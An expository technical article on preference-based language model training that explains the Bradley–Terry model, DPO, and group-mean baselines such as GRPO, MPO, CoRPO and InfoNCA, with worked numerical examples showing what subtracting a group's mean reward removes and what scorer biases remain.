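# Group-Mean Baselines and Reward-Deviation Weighting in Preference-Based Language Model Training

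## Preference data, reward scores and training on pairs

In preference-based training, developers adjust a language model using judgments about which answers are better. This stage normally follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. Imitation treats every example as equally right, whereas preference judgments can rank one acceptable answer above another.

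The older methods learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt (the user's request), one better and one worse. Many recent methods collect a group of responses to the same prompt, score each one, and learn from its deviation, which is how far its score lies above or below the group's average (the group mean). Both approaches use the same kind of data, and the group methods take most of their mathematics from the pairwise ones.

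### How preference data is made

Developers collect several responses to each prompt in a set. A scorer then judges the responses, either by choosing between two or by scoring each one separately. The scorer may be a human rater, a language model, or a reward model, which is a network trained to predict such judgments.

For InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked human labelers to rank four to nine responses at a time (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so nine responses yield 36. The labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so more than a quarter of the comparisons could have had the opposite result with a different labeler.

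According to the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), the usual reason for collecting comparisons is that numerical ratings are inconsistent, and asking which of two outputs is better avoids this problem. Scores have a practical advantage, however, which Chen, He and colleagues (2024) point out in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*. K responses need only K scores, while judging every pair separately takes K(K−1)/2 evaluations.

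Much of the research on group methods uses *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), a scored dataset built from 63,967 prompts in six public datasets. Four models wrote responses to each prompt, drawn at random from a pool of 17 that ranged from GPT-4 down to small open models. GPT-4 then scored every response from 1 to 5 on each of instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. When papers use a single score per response, it is usually the average of these four.

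GPT-4 saw all four responses to a prompt together when it gave these scores, and it had to write a reason for each. Cui and colleagues also collected overall ratings, for which GPT-4 saw one response at a time. On WebGPT, a set of human comparisons, a reward model trained with the overall ratings picked the human-preferred answer 62.0% of the time, while one trained with the four-part scores did so 65.2% of the time. On three other test sets, the two models were within a point of each other. The gap on WebGPT may come from joint scoring, which applies one standard to all four responses, or from the finer breakdown into four aspects. The experiment does not separate the two. For methods that compare responses within a group, a common standard within the group is clearly desirable.

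### The Bradley–Terry model

To learn from comparisons one needs a rule that connects them to scores. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that also underlies the Elo ratings of chess players. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

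where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%. These points are on the model's own scale. A one-mark lead in GPT-4's ratings need not correspond to a 73% chance of winning.

Now add the same constant $c$ to both scores:

$$\frac{e^{r_1+c}}{e^{r_1+c}+e^{r_2+c}}=\frac{e^{c}\,e^{r_1}}{e^{c}\,(e^{r_1}+e^{r_2})}=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}.$$

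Under the Bradley–Terry model, adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences. Scores of 8 and 7 predict the same choices as scores of 3 and 2, and the constant can differ between prompts. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two scoring functions equivalent when they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. Equivalent functions imply the same preferences and lead to the same best policy (the policy is the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses). *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes that the constant also cancels when a judge ranks a longer list under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. Doubling the scores, however, doubles every gap between them and makes the predictions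 more confident.

Comparisons within a prompt therefore cannot show whether the whole group was good or poor, though that information can still be useful. *AIR* (2025) compared training pairs with similar score gaps at different score levels, such as 9 against 7 and 3 against 1. Pairs whose better response scored 8 or more produced models 9.35 points stronger overall than pairs whose better response scored 6 or less. The score level therefore helped identify which pairs were worth training on, even though the training loss (the quantity that training minimizes) did not depend on it.

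### A reward model, then reinforcement learning

In one two-step method of training a model on preferences, developers first fit a reward model by minimising $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over all comparisons, where $y_w$ is the winning response and $y_l$ the losing one. The loss is small when the reward model scores the winner well above the loser. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the loss, so Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model after training to give the labelers' own example answers an average reward of zero. In a separate test, they split the labelers into five groups and trained five reward models, each on the choices of four groups. These models predicted the choices of labelers in their training groups 72.4% of the time and the choices of labelers in the remaining group 69.6% of the time, roughly the rate at which two labelers agree.

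In the reinforcement learning step, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. The objective for a prompt $x$ is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model (a frozen copy of the starting model), and $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}$ is an average over responses that the policy writes. The logarithm in the second term is the log-ratio of a response, which is positive when the response is more likely under the policy than under the reference model and negative when it is less likely. Its average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes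 this divergence. Without the penalty, the policy could learn to produce strange text on which the reward model's scores are unreliable.

Ouyang and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that trains an extra network to predict the reward. GRPO, a later algorithm, uses the group mean instead of that network.

### Direct Preference Optimization

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues began from the known solution to the objective above:

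$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

In words, the best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them towards high-scoring responses. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible response, far too many to compute. But solving the equation for the score gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x),$$

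and the awkward term is the same for every response to the prompt. It is exactly the kind of constant that drops out of a Bradley–Terry comparison. What remains is a loss that involves only the two language models. Write $\rho_\theta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the log-ratio of a response. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho_\theta(y_w)-\rho_\theta(y_l)]\big)\Big].$$

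The other symbols are:

- $x$, the prompt, with $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one
- $\mathbb{E}$, the average over all such triples in the dataset
- $\pi_\theta$, the policy, whose adjustable parameters are $\theta$
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the frozen reference model
- $\beta$, a positive number that scales the log-ratios (a larger value keeps the policy closer to the reference model)
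- $\sigma$, the logistic function

Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and the reference model assigns a log-probability of −120 to the preferred response in a pair and −110 to the rejected one. (Such values are ordinary because the probability of a long text is the product of many small probabilities.) At the start the policy equals the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0)=0.693$. After some training, the policy's log-probabilities are −115 and −112. The log-ratios are now +5 and −2, their difference is 7, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.7)=0.403$. The size of the next update from this pair is proportional to $\sigma(-0.7)=0.33$, down from 0.5. DPO thus makes smaller updates once the preferred response has gained on the rejected one relative to the reference model, even if the policy still assigns the rejected response a higher probability, as it does here (−112 against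 −115).

The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so the policy could have reached the same loss while making the preferred response less likely than before. If the log-probabilities had moved to −121 and −118, the log-ratios would be −1 and −8, and their difference would still be 7. Chen and colleagues found that the probability of preferred responses did fall during DPO training.

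### Off-policy and on-policy data

UltraFeedback's responses came from 17 other models, so they are off-policy data for nearly any model trained on them. On-policy data consists of responses sampled from the model being trained. The distinction matters for DPO because its loss acts only on responses in the dataset. According to *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), the loss does not explicitly train the model towards good responses that the dataset lacks. Reinforcement learning samples new responses during training and can reward good ones when they appear.

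Developers can bring DPO closer to on-policy training by having the starting model write the responses. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) sampled five responses per UltraFeedback prompt, scored them with a small ranking model, and kept the best and the worst. They generated the data once, before training, so the responses gradually went out of date as the policy changed.

The recipe is still in use. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Japanese and English model trained with DPO and no reinforcement learning. Its developers sampled four responses per prompt and had a judge model score most of them for helpfulness from 1 to 10. They kept the highest and the lowest if the highest scored above 6 and was at least 2 points above the lowest. For their 8-billion-parameter model, this procedure and a similar one for safety prompts produced 154,561 pairs.

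### Four scores, one pair

Keeping only the best and worst responses to each prompt discards much of the information in the reward scores. For example, two prompts might each have four responses, scored 9, 8, 8 and 3 for the first prompt and 9, 4, 4 and 3 for the second. Both groups produce the same training pair, in which a response scored 9 is preferred to one scored 3. Yet the middle responses in the first group are nearly as good as the best one and above the group mean of 7, while those in the second are nearly as bad as the worst one and below the group mean of 5. A model trained on these pairs gets no signal about any of the middle responses.

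Converting scores to pairs also discards the size of the gap between them. DPO's loss uses only the order of the scores, so a pair scored 9 and 8 counts as much as one scored 9 and 3. *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) describes this as a target of 1 for the preferred response and 0 for the other, which leaves no way to express a near-tie. Filters like the two-point minimum gap for LLM-jp-4 remove near-ties, but the remaining pairs still count equally.

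In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) trained an open chat model that became a template for later work. They paired UltraFeedback's highest-scoring response to each prompt with a random one of the other three, rather than always using the worst as the loser, because they wanted more variety and a harder task. Two of the four responses to each prompt still went unused.

The simplest remedy is to train on every pair. Four responses make six pairs, and DPO can use them all unchanged. Chen and colleagues tried this on UltraFeedback with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and found no gain. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed older model, the model trained on all six pairs won 90.29% of the time, against 90.60% for the model trained on one pair. It won 48.1% of direct comparisons with the one-pair model. Chen and colleagues call the all-pairs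 version harmful, which seems too strong, given that Tunstall and colleagues report an uncertainty of about one point for the 90.60% figure. Pairing the best response with each of the other three did somewhat better, winning 91.60% on AlpacaEval and 58.1% against the one-pair model, though its score on another benchmark, MT-Bench, fell from 7.34 to 7.22.

The other common complaint is about computation. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, object that all-pairs DPO adds a lot of it and may make training unstable. Some of the added computation is avoidable. Four responses make six pairs, so each response appears in three of them, and a program can compute its log-ratio once and reuse it. Ouyang and colleagues did the equivalent for their reward model, and found that keeping all of a prompt's comparisons together also stopped the model from overfitting.

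Training on all pairs recovers the full order of the group but not the size of the gaps between scores. A pair scored 9 and 8 counts as much as a pair scored 9 and 3, and the two responses tied at 8 get no label as a pair. Gupta and colleagues' own method, MPO, replaces the pairs with a set-contrast loss, which raises the joint share of a preferred set of responses against a rejected set.

### Three meanings of "bias"

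Papers on group methods use "bias" to mean three separate faults. They often say that using more responses reduces bias, but more responses do not fix all three.

Sampling error arises because only a few responses were drawn. The average trip length of three passengers on a full train may be well off the average for the whole train, but the average of three hundred will probably be close. Gupta and colleagues define "alignment bias" as the gap between the traits a model learns from $n$ preferred responses per prompt and the traits of acceptable responses in general. This gap is sampling error, and they prove that it shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as $n$ grows, which is the usual rate for the error in an average of independent draws.

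Scorer bias is a systematic error, so scoring more answers does not remove it. The best-known case is a judge model that favours long answers. A larger group may even worsen this bias because it contains more long answers to pick from. The remedies involve changing the data or the scorer. The LLM-jp-4 developers dropped any pair in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. Cui and colleagues mixed models of different sizes from the same family so that one writing style would appear at several levels of quality.

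Estimator bias is the gap, caused by the formula itself, between the average value of an estimate and the quantity it is supposed to estimate. Suppose someone reads an accurate thermometer on ten random days and reports the highest reading as the year's maximum. The answer will usually be too low, because the hottest day is unlikely to be among the ten. If a thousand people did this, the average of their answers would still be too low. Estimator bias comes up chiefly with GRPO and its relatives, which use a handful of scores to estimate the direction in which to change the policy.

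## What subtracting the group mean removes and what it leaves

Suppose a scorer gives four responses to one prompt the scores 9, 7, 5 and 3. The group mean is 6, and the deviations are +3, +1, −1 and −3. The deviations in a group always add to zero, so if a method changes each response's probability in proportion to its deviation, the total increase equals the total decrease.

### A deviation is an average of score differences

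Write $r_i$ for the score of response $i$, $G$ for the number of responses in the group and $\bar r$ for the group mean. Then

$$r_i-\bar r \;=\; r_i-\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j \;=\; \frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_i-r_j).$$

The last step works because $r_i$ is the average of $G$ copies of itself. A response's deviation is therefore the average of its score differences from every member of the group, itself included. For the response scored 9, the differences are 0, 2, 4 and 6, which average 3, and for the response scored 7 they are −2, 0, 2 and 4, which average 1. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) write GRPO's deviations in this form in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*

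Some methods compare each response with the mean of the others. The response scored 9 is then 4 points above 5, the mean of 7, 5 and 3. This multiplies every deviation by $G/(G-1)$, which is 4/3 for this group of four. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) note in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* that this has the same effect as changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step.

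A pair is simply a group of two. Scores of 9 and 3 have deviations of +3 and −3, half the gap in each direction. (If a method also divides by the group's standard deviation, these become +1 and −1 whatever the gap, so only the order of the two scores matters.)

### Squared errors and logistic losses

The same equality can hold for a whole loss. In the derivation of DPO, the best policy's scaled log-ratios match the scores up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. Let $a_i=r_i-\beta\rho_\theta(y_i)$ be the part of a score that the policy's scaled log-ratio does not account for. Under the best policy, $a_i$ is the same for every response to the prompt. A loss can push the policy towards this state by penalizing the squared difference between every two $a_i$, or by penalizing each one's squared distance from their average $\bar a$. Expanding the squares gives

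$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(a_i-a_j)^2 = 2G\sum_i a_i^2-2G^2\bar a^2 = 2G\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2.$$

The double sum counts each pair twice, so

$$\sum_{i<j}(a_i-a_j)^2 = G\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2.$$

At the start of training, the log-ratios are zero, so the $a_i$ equal the scores. For scores of 9, 7, 5 and 3, the squared gaps between the six pairs are 4, 16, 36, 4, 16 and 4, which add up to 80. The squared deviations from the mean are 9, 1, 1 and 9, which add up to 20, a quarter of the pairwise total.

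With squared errors, then, fitting all the pairwise differences is the same as fitting the deviations, up to a factor of the group size. This is an algebraic identity, so it holds for both off-policy and on-policy responses. *Trinity-RFT* (2025), on a software framework for reinforcement learning, starts from the pairwise loss and takes one step from the current policy, and the pairwise gaps become deviations multiplied by the group size. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds a general account of group-mean training on the same derivation. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (Tang, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from the squared distance to the average and, with two responses, arrives at a pairwise loss that resembles IPO, an existing alternative to DPO.

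Zhou and colleagues prove a similar result for updates that multiply each response's deviation by the direction that makes the response more likely. When each response is left out of its own mean, such an update is exactly an average over all pairs of responses, with each pair weighted in proportion to its score gap.

DPO's logistic loss has no such equality. When DPO trains on all pairs, the upward push on the best response $y_i$ is proportional to a sum with one term, $\sigma(\beta[\rho_\theta(y_j)-\rho_\theta(y_i)])$, for each response $y_j$ it beats. At the start each term is 0.5, so in a group of four the sum is 1.5. Suppose the best response's scaled log-ratio is still 0 while those of the other three have moved to 4, −2 and −2. Their average is still 0, so under the squared loss the push on the best response would be the same as before. Under DPO it falls to 0.98 + 0.12 + 0.12 = 1.22,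 because it depends on each response's log-ratio and not only on the group average.

DPO also ignores the size of the score gaps, which matters from the first step. In all-pairs DPO, each response's initial push is half the number of responses it beats minus half the number that beat it, so the first step is in effect that of a group-mean method applied to ranks. For scores of 9, 7, 5 and 3, the pushes are +1.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, which are proportional to the deviations from the mean only because the scores are evenly spaced. Scores of 10, 3, 2 and 1 produce the same pushes, but their deviations from the mean of 4 are +6, −1, −2 and −3. All-pairs DPO would therefore push the response scored 3 up, while a group-mean method would push it down.

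*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that a variant of GRPO is "pairwise equivalent" to DPO "up to positive weighting" when answers are either right or wrong. Both updates combine the same differences between right and wrong answers, but DPO's weights depend on the current policy. With right-or-wrong scores, different positive weights cannot reverse the push on any response, because a right answer wins all its comparisons and a wrong one loses all of them. With graded scores, different weights can reverse the push, as happens to the response scored 3.

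Group-mean and pairwise methods therefore differ less than their names suggest. A method that fits all pairwise differences with a squared loss is already a group-mean method. The usual DPO recipe differs in that it keeps only one pair per group and uses which response scored higher, but not by how much. Comparing this recipe with a group-mean method changes both things at once, so a win for the group-mean method doesn't show that subtracting the mean was responsible.

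### Shifts that cancel and biases that remain

Suppose the scorer gives every response to one prompt 2 points too many. The scores 9, 7, 5 and 3 become 11, 9, 7 and 5. The mean rises from 6 to 8, and the deviations are still +3, +1, −1 and −3. Any amount added equally to the whole group cancels in this way, as it does in the Bradley–Terry model. This is useful when, for example, a scorer is stricter about mathematics than about poetry.

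A taste for long answers behaves differently. Suppose the scorer adds one point per hundred words, and the four responses have 100, 100, 200 and 800 words:

| Fair score | Words | Length bonus | Score given | Fair deviation | Deviation from scores given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 100 | 1 | 10 | +3 | +1 |
| 7 | 100 | 1 | 8 | +1 | −1 |
| 5 | 200 | 2 | 7 | −1 | −2 |
| 3 | 800 | 8 | 11 | −3 | +2 |

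The worst response now has the highest deviation, and the second-best has fallen below the mean. Subtraction has removed only the average bonus of 3 points, so each deviation still includes the difference between that response's own bonus and the average. If all four responses had 300 words, the bias would cancel completely. Comparing responses in pairs doesn't avoid the problem, since a comparison of the first and last would also favour the wrong one (11 against 10). Gupta and colleagues acknowledge in their MPO paper that systemic biases in the reward source could affect the split into preferred and rejected responses.

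Like comparisons within a prompt, deviations don't show whether the whole group was good or poor, and they still depend on the scorer's scale.

### Where the mean divides a group

Some methods use the mean only to sort responses into a preferred and a rejected set. Gupta and colleagues define a response as preferred if its score is strictly above the mean and rejected otherwise. If the scores are 9, 7, 5 and 3, the mean is 6, so the first two responses are preferred and the last two are rejected.

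The result is less sensible for scores of 10, 6, 6 and 6. The one excellent response raises the mean to 7, so the three decent responses fall into the rejected set. If the first response had also scored 6, the other three would not have been below the mean. Whether the method treats a response as good or bad can therefore depend on the other responses in its group.

A group of bad responses has the opposite problem. Scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 have a mean of 2.5, so the responses scored 4 and 3 count as preferred even if a person would reject all four. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, point out that this is common early in training and on difficult tasks, when most answers fail. They replace the mean with

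$$b=\max(R_{\min},\,\bar r),$$

where $R_{\min}$ is the lowest score that counts as correct. If $R_{\min}$ is 5, the four responses receive −1, −2, −3 and −4, and none gets a positive signal. Garg and colleagues tested the change on models that they trained to judge candidate solutions to coding or mathematics problems. Models trained on coding did better on mathematics with the new rule than with GRPO, and the reverse also held.

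The rule doesn't help the three responses scored 6 in the group with a 10, because that group's mean of 7 is already above 5. It also weakens the protection against a generous scorer. If the scorer added 4 points to each score in the bad group, the scores would be 8, 7, 6 and 5, the baseline would be their mean of 6.5, and two bad responses would again get a positive signal. Garg and colleagues intend the rule for tasks where correctness is objective, and they say that how to choose the threshold is an open question even there. For a request such as "write a birthday poem", $R_{\min}$ is harder to choose.

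When all scores are equal, every deviation is zero, and Gupta and colleagues note that training may skip such a prompt. Equal scores are rare with fine grading but common when answers are simply right or wrong. If the policy answers correctly with probability $p$, all $G$ answers have the same score with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) uses this formula to count groups with no contrast. With four answers, the probability is 12.5% when $p$ is 0.5 and about 66% when $p$ is 0.9.

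### Medians, thresholds and the top and bottom few

There are several other ways to divide a group. Here are the responses that count as preferred under four rules, with a fixed threshold of 5:

| Scores | Above the mean | Above the median | At least 5 | Top two of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 7, 5, 3 | 9, 7 | 9, 7 | 9, 7, 5 | 9, 7 |
| 10, 6, 6, 6 | 10 | 10 | all | 10 and one 6 |
| 10, 3, 2, 1 | 10 | 10, 3 | 10 | 10, 3 |
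| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 4, 3 | 4, 3 | none | 4, 3 |
| 6, 6, 6, 6 | none | none | all | any two |

**The median** hardly moves when one score is extreme. In the group scored 10, 6, 6 and 6, the median is 6, so the three decent responses are at distance zero and get no push in either direction. A method that rejects everything not strictly above the median still rejects them. The median does worse on 10, 3, 2 and 1, where it makes the response scored 3 preferred. Distances from the median also need not add up to zero, so they lose the link with pairwise differences.

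Kim (2026), in *MC-GRPO*, tried the median as the baseline in reinforcement learning with small groups. In an earlier test, reversing the signs of randomly chosen advantages had steadily lowered accuracy. Kim then trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. With two responses per prompt in each update, accuracy was 78.90% with the mean and 83.54% with the median. With eight, the difference almost disappeared, at 84.53% and 84.60%. The median version drew one extra response per prompt, but this can't explain the whole gain, since the mean version reached only 81.34% with four responses. Kim also replaced the standard deviation with a median-based measure of spread, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the median baseline.

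**A fixed threshold** is the only one of the four rules that can accept or reject a whole group. It also works with a single response per prompt. However, it doesn't correct for a scorer that scores too high on some prompts and too low on others. If the scorer adds 2 points to scores of 9, 7, 5 and 3, all four responses pass a threshold of 5.

Taking a fixed number of responses from the top and bottom of each group guarantees that both sets have members, and it can leave out the middle, where small scoring errors matter most. In their on-policy experiments with MPO, Gupta and colleagues sampled five responses, preferred the top two and rejected the bottom two, so those results don't test splitting at the mean. This rule labels some responses as preferred even when the whole group is bad, and some as rejected even when the whole group is good. Ties also force an arbitrary choice. The most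 extreme response is not always the most useful. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025), a study of how to choose pairs for DPO, recommends using the best of all the samples as the preferred response but the worst of only five random samples as the rejected one, because rejected responses worked well at about two standard deviations below the mean.

**A running average.** When there is only one response per prompt, there is no group mean to subtract. One remedy, which Tang and colleagues describe, is to train a separate function that estimates the constant for each prompt. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, use a single number for all prompts instead. Their data consist of separate responses with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For UltraFeedback they made these labels with a fixed threshold: a helpfulness score of 5 was a thumbs-up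 and anything lower a thumbs-down. The loss for a response is

$$-\log\sigma(\beta\rho_\theta-\delta)\ \text{for a thumbs-up},\qquad -\log\sigma(\delta-\beta\rho_\theta)\ \text{for a thumbs-down}.$$

The running average, $\delta$, is the mean of the policy's scaled log-ratios rather than of the scorer's scores. It is halfway between the averages for thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses, and it changes during training. It does not affect which responses count as good.

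Jung and colleagues prove that, for one good and one bad response, the sum of these two losses is always larger than DPO's loss on the pair. The gap is smallest when $\delta$ is the mean of the pair's two scaled log-ratios. Even with that $\delta$, the summed logistic loss on a group of two is not proportional to its pairwise version, DPO's loss. At the start of training, the sum is 1.386 and DPO's loss is 0.693, a ratio of 2. When the scaled log-ratios reach +1 and −1, the sum is 0.627 and DPO's loss is 0.127, a ratio of about 5.

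Because $\delta$ pools all prompts, differences between prompts no longer cancel. In Jung and colleagues' example, a model writes well but codes badly, so most of its thumbs-up data comes from writing prompts and most of its thumbs-down data from coding prompts. Training may then mix up the subject with the quality of the answer. They correct for this by giving more weight to thumbs-down examples whose prompts resemble those in the thumbs-up data. This correction was unnecessary when every prompt had both a good and a bad response, so they could test $\delta$ alone. Adding $\delta$ to the loss clearly improved win rates, and the result was better than DPO's in two of the four combinations of model and dataset.

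## Contrasting above-average with below-average responses

Splitting a group of responses at its mean reward gives a preferred set and a rejected set, and training then needs a loss that favours the preferred set. *SWEPO* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, December 2024) presents such a set-contrast loss. The name stands for Simultaneous Weighted Preference Optimization, where "weighted" means that the loss can give more weight to responses far from the mean. The method was renamed MPO in 2025. The loss also works without these weights, and its main properties are easiest to see in that form.

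### From four scores to one loss

For the scores 9, 7, 5 and 3, the calculation has five steps.

1. The mean is 6, so the responses scored 9 and 7 form the preferred set $Y^+$, and those scored 5 and 3 form the rejected set $Y^-$. The scores play no further part.
2. Take each response's log-ratio $\rho_\theta(y_i)$ and multiply it by $\beta$, as in DPO.
3. Exponentiate the result to get $u_i$. It equals 1 if the policy and the reference model give the response the same probability, and it exceeds 1 if the policy has made the response more likely.
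4. Divide the preferred set's total by the total for the whole group. This is the preferred set's share, $S$.
5. The loss is the negative log of that share.

In symbols,

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log S,\qquad S=\frac{\sum_{i\in Y^+}u_i}{\sum_{i\in Y^+}u_i+\sum_{j\in Y^-}u_j},\qquad u_i=e^{\beta\rho_\theta(y_i)}.$$

At the start of training all log-ratios are zero, so every $u_i$ is 1, the share is 2/4 and the loss is $-\log 0.5=0.693$. The share only compares how much the policy has changed each response's probability, so a share of 50% doesn't mean that the policy writes one of the two preferred responses half the time. The probabilities of those two responses are tiny.

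With one response on each side, the share is

$$\frac{u_w}{u_w+u_l}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta[\rho_\theta(y_w)-\rho_\theta(y_l)]}}=\sigma\big(\beta[\rho_\theta(y_w)-\rho_\theta(y_l)]\big),$$

and its negative log is DPO's loss. The set-contrast loss therefore extends the Bradley–Terry comparison from two responses to two sets. Like DPO's loss, it depends only on differences between log-ratios, so the preferred responses can become less likely while the loss improves.

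### The push on each response

Write $A$ for the preferred set's total and $B$ for the rejected set's. The loss is then $-\log A+\log(A+B)$. The derivative of $u_i$ with respect to $\beta\rho_\theta(y_i)$ is $u_i$ itself, which gives

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial(\beta\rho_i)}=\frac{u_i}{A+B}-\frac{u_i}{A}=-\frac{u_i}{A}\cdot\frac{B}{A+B}\ \ (\text{preferred}),\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial(\beta\rho_j)}=\frac{u_j}{A+B}\ \ (\text{rejected}).$$

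Training moves against the derivative. Each preferred response gets an upward push equal to its fraction of the preferred total times the rejected set's share. Each rejected response gets a downward push equal to its own share of the whole group. At the start, the responses scored 9 and 7 each get ½ × ½ = 0.25 upward, and those scored 5 and 3 each get 0.25 downward. (The push on the log-ratio itself is $\beta$ times this.)

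Suppose that after some training the scaled log-ratios are +1, 0, 0 and −1. The values of $u_i$ are 2.72, 1, 1 and 0.37, the preferred set's share is 73%, and the loss is 0.313. The pushes are now +0.197, +0.072, −0.197 and −0.072. Most of the upward push goes to the preferred response that has already risen, and most of the downward push goes to the rejected response that has fallen least.

How a group's responses split around the mean affects how much the group influences training. Scores of 10, 6, 6 and 6 put one response above the mean, so the loss starts at 1.386 and that response gets a push of +0.75. Scores of 9, 9, 9 and 1 put three above the mean, so the loss starts at 0.288 and those three share a total push of +0.25. Early in training, a group with one unusually good response therefore has three times the influence of a group with one unusually bad response.

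### Only the preferred set's total counts

Suppose the two preferred responses have $u$ values of 3 and 3 and the two rejected ones have 1 and 1. The preferred share is 6/8 and the loss is 0.288. Both stay the same if the preferred values are instead 5.9 and 0.1, even though one preferred response is then well below both rejected ones. The loss therefore doesn't reward the policy for ranking the 9 above the 7, or for keeping both above the 5.

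The loss would not create this imbalance by itself, since it pushes every preferred response upward. But the responses share a network, so raising one can lower another, and the loss does little to correct this. In the lopsided case, the lagging response gets a push of 0.004 and the leading one gets 0.246. In a later paper, Gupta and colleagues count it as an advantage that preferred responses don't compete with one another. They are right that the responses don't compete, but nothing makes them rise together.

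### Rejected responses head towards zero

The downward push on a rejected response equals its share, which is positive whenever the policy gives the response any probability. Gupta and colleagues prove that the loss reaches its minimum only as the probability of every rejected response goes to zero. This applies equally to a response scored 1 and to a response scored 8 in a group scored 9, 9, 8 and 8 (mean 8.5).

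Training usually stops long before that point. Gupta and colleagues trained for one pass through the data, and many of their runs used $\beta=0.01$. At that setting, and with equal log-ratios within each set, raising the preferred share from 50% to 99% requires a gap of about 460 between the log-ratios of the two sets. The minimum shows which way the loss pushes decent but below-average responses, but it is a poor guide to how unlikely they are when training ends.

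### Matching a distribution instead

InfoNCA, the method that Chen and colleagues introduced for scored data, gives every response its own target. The scores become target shares $t_i$, and the loss compares them with the policy's current shares $q_i$:

$$t_i=\frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}},\qquad q_i=\frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j},\qquad \mathcal L=-\sum_i t_i\log q_i.$$

The temperature $\alpha$ sets how strongly the targets favour high scores. As it approaches zero, the best response's target approaches 100%, and with two responses the loss becomes the DPO loss.

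The push on each response is $t_i-q_i$. With $\alpha=2$, the targets for responses scored 9, 7, 5 and 3 are 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. Each response starts at 25%, so the first pushes are +0.39, −0.01, −0.16 and −0.22. The response scored 7 is above the mean but moves slightly down, because InfoNCA in effect compares $e^{r_i/\alpha}$ with the group's average of $e^{r/\alpha}$, which high scores dominate. With $\alpha=10$, the pushes are +0.079, +0.020, −0.029 and −0.069, which are roughly proportional to the deviations, so at a high temperature the first step of InfoNCA is close to a group-mean update.

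InfoNCA stops changing the model when the shares match the targets. At that point the gaps between scaled log-ratios equal the gaps between scores divided by $\alpha$, so the model favours a response slightly worse than the best only slightly less. MPO might put the same response in the rejected set and push its probability towards zero.

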